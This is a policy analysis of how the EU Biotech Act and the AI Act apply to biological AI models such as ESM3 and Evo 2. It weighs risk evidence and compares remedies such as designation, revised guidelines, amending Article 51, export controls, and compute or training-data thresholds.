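EU health ministers agreed their position on the directive on 17 June 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). Parliament has since adopted its own position, according to *GM microbes* (2026) by Save Our Seeds, which campaigns against looser rules on releasing modified microbes. Members of Parliament accepted some loosening of these rules but voted to keep monitoring after release and to let member states ban microbes authorised at EU level. Negotiators planned to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026. These positions don't cover synthesis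 screening or AI models, which are in the regulation.

The regulation was at a much earlier stage in mid-2026. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* explained that the text was still awaiting translation into all EU languages before formal scrutiny, although both institutions had begun to look at it. The Commission published a staff working document with its supporting evidence on 27 May, more than five months after the proposal. Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July, included progress on the file in its programme.

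Parliament's lead negotiator on the regulation is Vytenis Andriukaitis, a former EU health commissioner. Calea Europeană's *Organizații europene din domeniul cancerului și al bolilor rare cer ca EU* describes a meeting he attended on 12 October 2026 with patient groups, doctors and industry, where participants asked for faster clinical trials, less bureaucracy and more equal access to new treatments across the EU. By late November there was no widely reported Parliament vote or Council position on the regulation. Any amendments on biological models will appear in Parliament's file for the procedure, 2025/0406(COD).

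The biggest political fight over the regulation is about drug monopolies. The proposal would give some new medicines an extra 12 months of protection from competition if, among other conditions, at least one manufacturing step took place in the EU. Ministers were divided over the extension in June (Euronews, *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate*, 2026). Biosecurity could benefit from the lack of attention, since few people have a reason to oppose screening. It could also suffer, because a dispute over medicine prices would delay the whole regulation, and negotiators who are busy with patents may leave vague provisions on AI unchanged.

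The Biotech Act has no firm adoption date. On 1 October, Greece's health minister named completing the discussion of the biotechnology legislation as a priority for his country's Council presidency, according to Newsbomb's *Κοινές προμήθειες στην ΕΕ για τα κρίσιμα φάρμακα*. Greece holds the presidency in the second half of 2027. If he meant the Biotech Act, at least one government expects negotiations to last until then, and suppliers would need time to prepare after that.

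### The second Biotech Act

The Commission is also preparing a second Biotech Act, on industrial biotechnology and biomanufacturing. In April 2026 Amand-Eeckhout expected the proposal later in the year, and Mondaq reported in the summer that work had officially begun. The Commission's industry department is leading the work, while its health department is responsible for the first Act. Neither account mentions plans for biosecurity rules or duties on AI developers.

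The second Biotech Act could still matter for screening because the first is ambiguous about whether it covers orders unrelated to health. Article 1(3) applies the first Act to *health* biotechnology, but the definition of a product of concern isn't limited to health, and Article 43 refers to any person in the EU. A company that ordered a listed sequence for industrial research could argue that the checks don't apply to it. That argument should fail, because screening is meant to protect public health whatever the customer's business. But a supplier shouldn't have to resolve this question before deciding whether to check an order, and legislators could settle it with one sentence in either Act.

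## Should the Act reach these models, and what would have to change?

The case for closing the gap in the AI Act depends largely on how dangerous biological models are, which nobody has measured directly. Researchers have instead judged one model from its documentation, reviewed the published studies, scored dozens of tools by their abilities, and tested whether chatbots can operate them.

### What researchers have measured so far

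Qureshi and colleagues used a seven-step risk chain, which breaks a biological attack into the steps an attacker would have to complete, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. For each step, they used ESM3's documentation to judge whether access to the model could plausibly make that step easier. They rated each answer "likely", "realistic possibility" or "unlikely", terms from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. They concluded that ESM3 could help with four steps: design, building, learning from tests and weaponisation.

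They argue that easing several steps matters even if the tool removes none of them. Suppose an attack succeeds only if every step does, and the steps are independent. Its chance of success is then the product of seven probabilities:

P = p1 × p2 × … × p7

For example, if a tool made each of four steps 1.5 times as likely to succeed, P would rise by a factor of 1.5^4, or about five. But P can still be close to zero if another step is very unlikely to succeed and software barely affects it.

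The chain has the least detail at that point. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that it treats obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step. They ran no experiments to check their ratings. They also studied ESM3 Open without discussing the viral sequences that its developers left out of the training data, although excluding them could lower some of the ratings.

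*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published research and is much more sceptical. It found no known case of a biological tool being used to cause real-world harm. Using the tools well takes expertise and resources that few people have, and the tools still fail in unexpected ways at their core tasks. Drug researchers, for instance, got worse results from AlphaFold's predicted structures than from structures measured in the laboratory. Qureshi and colleagues describe the review as holding that a tool must affect the whole chain by itself before it counts. But the review asks only for research that covers the whole chain, including the laboratory work, and not just a model's abilities on a computer.

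The half of Peppin and colleagues' review that deals with chatbots is out of date, because it relies mainly on studies of models from the GPT-4 generation. According to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), by April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both rated their newest models as giving meaningful help to users with some technical background. The half on biological tools is more current, since the experts Teran interviewed described steady refinement of these tools and no fundamental shift. Peppin and colleagues also warn against treating their findings as a dismissal of the risk, which they would consider irresponsible.

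In a March 2025 report summarised by Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge, the US National Academies' experts thought that current or near-term tools could help design harmful molecules, including toxins. They judged that modifying or creating pathogens was beyond the tools of the time, and they knew of no datasets that could train a model to do it. Researchers have since got Evo 2 to write sequences that closely resemble those of human pathogens, but nobody has shown that those sequences would work.

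By that distinction, misuse of a protein model such as ESM3 is more realistic than misuse of a genome model such as Evo 2, but a toxin designed with it wouldn't spread from person to person. Misuse of a genome model could do much more harm, though there is weaker evidence that these models could enable it.

The broadest attempt to rank tools by hazard is the Global Risk Index, made by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team found 1,131 tools in eight categories and picked 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment. They scored each tool on its misusable abilities, its maturity and how easily people can obtain it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as red (high concern), 15 as amber (warranting a closer look case by case) and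 29 as needing no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools, or at least eight, are open source.

The team chose the 57 tools for being advanced, so its results don't show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The scores help researchers decide which tools to examine further, but don't estimate how likely an attack is. Outsiders can't check the scores. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which 57 tools the team assessed. Keeping the list private is a sensible precaution, but it means the public can't tell whether ESM3 or Evo 2 is on it.

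For the AI Act, the categories may matter more than the totals. The team defined them by task, such as protein engineering or predicting a pathogen's properties, and RAND's example of a worrying function is predicting which mutations might help a virus evade immunity. If most of the red tools perform only one such task, they would fall outside even the broadest reading of Article 3(63).

In one of the newest assessments, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading language models set up as agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Many of the agents scored around 80% when asked to pick a tool for a plainly described function, but did worse when the question involved a realistic design scenario. They could run ESM3 and one other tool, though not reliably, and more biological detail in the instructions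 didn't consistently help. The leading closed models often refused. The tasks were deliberately simple, and the results don't show how dangerous ESM3's output is.

None of this work tests whether people with a biological tool get further in a laboratory than similar people without one. Researchers have made that comparison for chatbots. An online post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, mentions a randomised trial of how much language models help novices with biological work, and argues that basic measurements of biological models are still missing.

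Such a trial would be harder to run for a biological tool. The participants would have to be trained scientists, and a realistic task could create something dangerous. Researchers could instead give teams a harmless task, such as improving an industrial enzyme with and without ESM3. That would show how much the model adds to a skilled team's work, though the result might be different for a pathogen.

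### The arguments for and against coverage

Hopkins thinks regulators shouldn't wait for proof, because letting developers build and spread dangerous capabilities without oversight is far riskier than regulating them. A government that waited for a documented attack would act too late to prevent it. The lack of known misuse is only weak evidence against her view, because most of the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and few people have both the skill to use them and a wish to cause mass harm.

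Sceptics can answer that the same could be said of almost any new technology. Peppin and colleagues want governments to support more precise accounts of how harm would happen, and better experiments to test them, before mandating assessments that lack rigour. But their review also recommends focusing on models made for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. The Act does nearly the opposite, so the sceptics' argument gives little support to its current boundary.

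The shortage of good tests is a stronger objection. Article 55 would require a developer to evaluate its model, but a score means little until someone decides which score is too high. Several experts told Teran that the field has produced evaluations without first agreeing on how much risk is tolerable, so a developer could spend months on tests that lead to no decision.

Supporters of coverage can point to Evo 2 as evidence that developers can assess or test biological models for risk, even with imperfect methods. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Evo 2's developers are among the few makers of biology-specific models to have adopted risk-assessment or testing practices like those now standard for leading chatbots. The Arc Institute did this without any legal duty, but too few other developers do the same for its example to be a good argument against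 regulation.

Critics also worry about the burden on universities, which produce most biological models, because a professor with two doctoral students can't run a compliance department. Hopkins replies that the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models and that the research exemption protects academic work. The exemption is less dependable than she suggests for a group that lets companies use its model, but the evidence supports her first point. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable than among biological models generally. Training at the scale of Evo 2 or the largest ESM3 also costs several million dollars, and a developer that can afford that can probably afford a few weeks of staff time for a risk assessment.

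That reply works less well for a small, hazardous tool, which might cost very little to train. It also doesn't deal with developers who would rather avoid Europe than comply. The Global Risk Index found tools from 76 countries. If a developer outside the EU excluded European users in its licence, anyone elsewhere with bad intentions could still use the model. Restrictions on access may also become easier to get around. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI systems to become better at approximating restricted tools from published papers and open-source software.

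The last major objection is economic. In its Biotech Act proposal, the Commission says that complex regulation makes the EU a less attractive place to turn research into products. It cites the European Economic Area's share of the world's commercial clinical trials, which fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, while China's rose from 5% to 18%. New duties on protein models could burden some of the companies that the Commission wants to help.

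These figures are a poor argument against regulating models. Clinical trials involve patients and have their own rules, and the decline happened before the AI Act became law. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, five organisations also argue that Europe needs better biosecurity to protect the gains it hopes to make from biotechnology. They want the EU to require risk assessments from developers of high-risk biological tools and to make some research funding conditional on biosecurity standards. Funding conditions could influence many university laboratories without any change to the AI Act, but they wouldn't affect companies that don't need public money.

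On present evidence, putting biological models as a class in the systemic-risk tier would be excessive. There is a better case for a small duty before release. A developer about to publish a model that handles human viruses could be required to review what the literature suggests the model can do, write down its conclusions and show them to an independent expert. This wouldn't require dangerous experiments or tests that don't exist yet. The Act doesn't offer that option, because Article 53 requires less than this and Article 55 requires much more.

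### Four possible remedies

Qureshi and colleagues discuss four ways to bring models like ESM3 under control, and the EU could combine them.

| Remedy | Legal basis | Who decides | Likely speed | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designate one model | Articles 3(63) and 51(1)(b) of the Act | The Commission | Months, if the evidence is ready | All other models |
| Revise the Guidelines | The Commission's reading of Article 3(63) | The Commission | Months | Single-task tools, and any risk assessment unless a designation follows |
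| Amend Article 51 | A new EU regulation | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Under a year to several years | Whatever the new criteria leave out |
| Add model weights to the export list | Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 | The Commission, within international commitments | Probably more than a year | Use inside the EU, and developers based elsewhere |

Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, but would prefer the Commission to revise the Guidelines as well. Designation would force the Commission to take a position on whether generality within biology is enough, and a provider that disagreed could take the question to court, which would be useful even if the Commission lost. Teran reports that Biohub has acquired EvolutionaryScale, so a decision on ESM3 could now be addressed to a non-profit research organisation.

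Hopkins prefers general guidance on biological models to case-by-case decisions by the AI Office. She argues that the Office might treat similar models differently and would miss models that nobody brought to its attention. With guidance, developers would also know before training whether the Act covered their models. But the Commission would have to write general criteria without having worked through any real cases, and it could easily make them too broad or too narrow. If it did, it could correct non-binding guidelines quickly.

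The effect would depend on how the Commission revised the Guidelines. If it simply counted biological sequences as language, ESM3 Open would still be below the compute threshold. If it dropped the language requirement, large chess and weather models would qualify too, and the Commission would have to exclude them again for being narrow. A test of generality within a domain could cover ESM3 Open, because it needn't depend on compute. But this test would be the hardest to apply, since the Commission would have to decide how broad a domain must be and how many tasks are enough.

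None of these revisions could extend the Act's scope. If the Court of Justice held that "significant generality" requires a broad range of subjects, revised Guidelines on biological models would have no effect.

An amendment would avoid that problem. Qureshi and colleagues suggest changing Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. Legislators would also have to remove the restriction to general-purpose models from Articles 3(65) and 55. They would have to rethink Annex XIII as well, because a small, specialised tool for redesigning viruses might become eligible for designation but still fail criteria based on size and reach.

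Amending the Act could take less time than passing it did. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was law by the following July. But legislators hurried because deadlines for high-risk systems were approaching, and they were mostly reducing the burden on companies. No comparable deadline would push them to add duties for biological models, and reopening Article 51 would invite every other company in the systemic-risk tier to ask for changes too.

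The dual-use regulation controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter generally needs permission from a national authority to send a listed item outside the EU, and making software available online to people abroad can count as an export. Qureshi and colleagues say that the list covers certain biotechnology items but not the weights of biological models. An exporter also needs permission for an unlisted item if it knows, or the authorities tell it, that the item may be intended for biological weapons. Listing weights would therefore matter mainly when nobody suspects the recipient of wanting them for that purpose.

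The Commission can update the export list by delegated act, but only within what member states have agreed in international export-control groups. For biology, that mainly means the Australia Group, which decides by consensus. A member state could impose national controls sooner on grounds of public security, but a developer could then upload the model from a country without them.

Open weights are an even bigger difficulty. The current list generally doesn't control software in the public domain, meaning software people may pass on freely. If that exception also applied to model weights, a developer could escape export control by publishing them. The EU could write a new entry that overrides the exception, but customs and licensing authorities can do little in practice to control a file that anyone can copy. Export control is better suited to private transfers, such as a company sending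 unreleased weights to a partner in another country.

### How one open genome model would fare

A hypothetical non-profit institute in Boston trains a genome model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion base pairs of DNA, including DNA from viruses that infect people. By the usual formula, training takes 6 × 20 billion × 8 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the threshold for the systemic-risk tier. In March 2027, the institute puts the weights online under a licence that allows anyone, including companies, to use and share them. In this example, the institute can't rely on the research exemption.

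Under the present rules, the institute would probably conclude that the Act's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't apply to it, and release the model without telling the AI Office.

If the Commission used designation, it would probably learn of the model when everyone else did. If the scientific panel raised an alert in April and the Commission issued a decision in October, other people would already have had seven months to copy the model. The decision would do little about that model, though it might make the institute more careful with its next one and would show other developers that the Commission was serious.

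Revised Guidelines would help earlier, because the institute could work out before release that its model was general-purpose. But its duties would be light, since the open-source exemption would leave it with only a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The summary might reveal that the model was trained on data from human viruses, which could lead the Commission to consider designation. However, the institute would publish the summary at about the same time as the weights.

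If Article 51 were amended, the Commission wouldn't have to argue about whether the model is general, so it might designate the model in July instead of October. The designation still wouldn't come before release, because the institute would use far too little compute to trigger the duty to notify the Commission in advance. To catch the model before release, legislators would have to add a new trigger for notification, perhaps based on training data.

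The export list would have no effect on an institute in Boston, because EU law doesn't control exports from the United States. If the institute were in Munich and the list overrode the exception for public-domain software, it would need permission before making the weights available outside the EU. Export control would then be the only one of the four remedies that could delay the release. But the institute could still give the model to anyone within the EU, and one of those users could illegally post it elsewhere.

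For an open model, the timing of a duty matters more than its legal basis. A short assessment due a month before release could be more useful than a complete Article 55 file due six months after it. Neither designation nor revised Guidelines can create a pre-release deadline for a model below 10^25 FLOP. Legislators could create one by amending the AI Act or by adding it to the Biotech Act while they negotiate the text. The second option would disrupt the rest of the AI Act less.

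### Would a compute threshold for biology work?

A deadline before release needs a trigger that developers can check for themselves. Training compute is the obvious candidate, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Only three publicly known models appeared to exceed that threshold when Halstead counted them in 2024.

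In the EU, the same threshold would cover the largest ESM3 model, Evo 2 and the imaginary model from Boston, but not ESM3 Open. It would probably also miss most narrow tools, since most biological models in Epoch AI's database have only tens of millions to a few billion parameters. Lowering the threshold to 10^21 FLOP would bring in ESM3 Open, but also many models that nobody considers dangerous.

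Biological models differ far more from one another than chatbots do. A model of crop genomes could use a thousand times as much compute as one that predicts how a human virus might change, yet be far less worrying. Halstead therefore expects compute to identify high-risk biological tools less reliably than it identifies capable chatbots. Peppin and colleagues call compute thresholds impractical for biological tools, because these need much less compute than leading general-purpose models.

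Peppin and colleagues also point out that if the definition of a biological model depends on the share of biological data in training, a developer could avoid it by adding enough other data to fall below the limit. In the EU, this might backfire, because a model trained on trillions of added words of English might learn to write English, and it would then meet the language test in the Commission's existing Guidelines.

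Training compute gives a rough idea of who can afford to comply. A training run of 10^23 FLOP probably costs several hundred thousand dollars, judging by Epoch AI's figure for a run ten times as large. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to exempt small laboratories from an expensive duty, as long as nobody assumes that models below it are safe.

Training data would be a more direct guide to hazard. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) argue that the type of data used to train a biological model is closely tied to its capabilities, including those that raise biosecurity concerns. RAND has recommended protecting biological datasets as well as tools, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A rule could, for instance, require an assessment from anyone who trains a model on a substantial collection of sequences from viruses that infect people.

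Epoch AI's survey gives a rough idea of how many developers such a rule might affect. Among the 1,009 models with information about their training data, 38 (just under 4%) used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences that developers use mainly for models of pathogens. The true share would be higher because other databases also contain human viruses, but the rule would still not affect most protein and drug-design models.

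The Commission could start using this idea without an amendment. Training data is already among the criteria in Annex XIII, and the Commission could specify that data on dangerous human pathogens counts in favour of designation. This would apply only to models that already count as general-purpose, so it might cover a future model like Evo 2 but not a single-task tool trained on the same viruses.

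A data trigger has weaknesses of its own. Fine-tuning can add the missing data later, so the rule would have to cover people who fine-tune models as well as those who train them from scratch. It would be hard to enforce against anyone who kept their model private. It would also fall mostly on laboratories that design vaccines or track outbreaks, because they have the best reasons to train on human viruses. They could manage a short assessment before release, but many would struggle to meet all the duties in Article 55.
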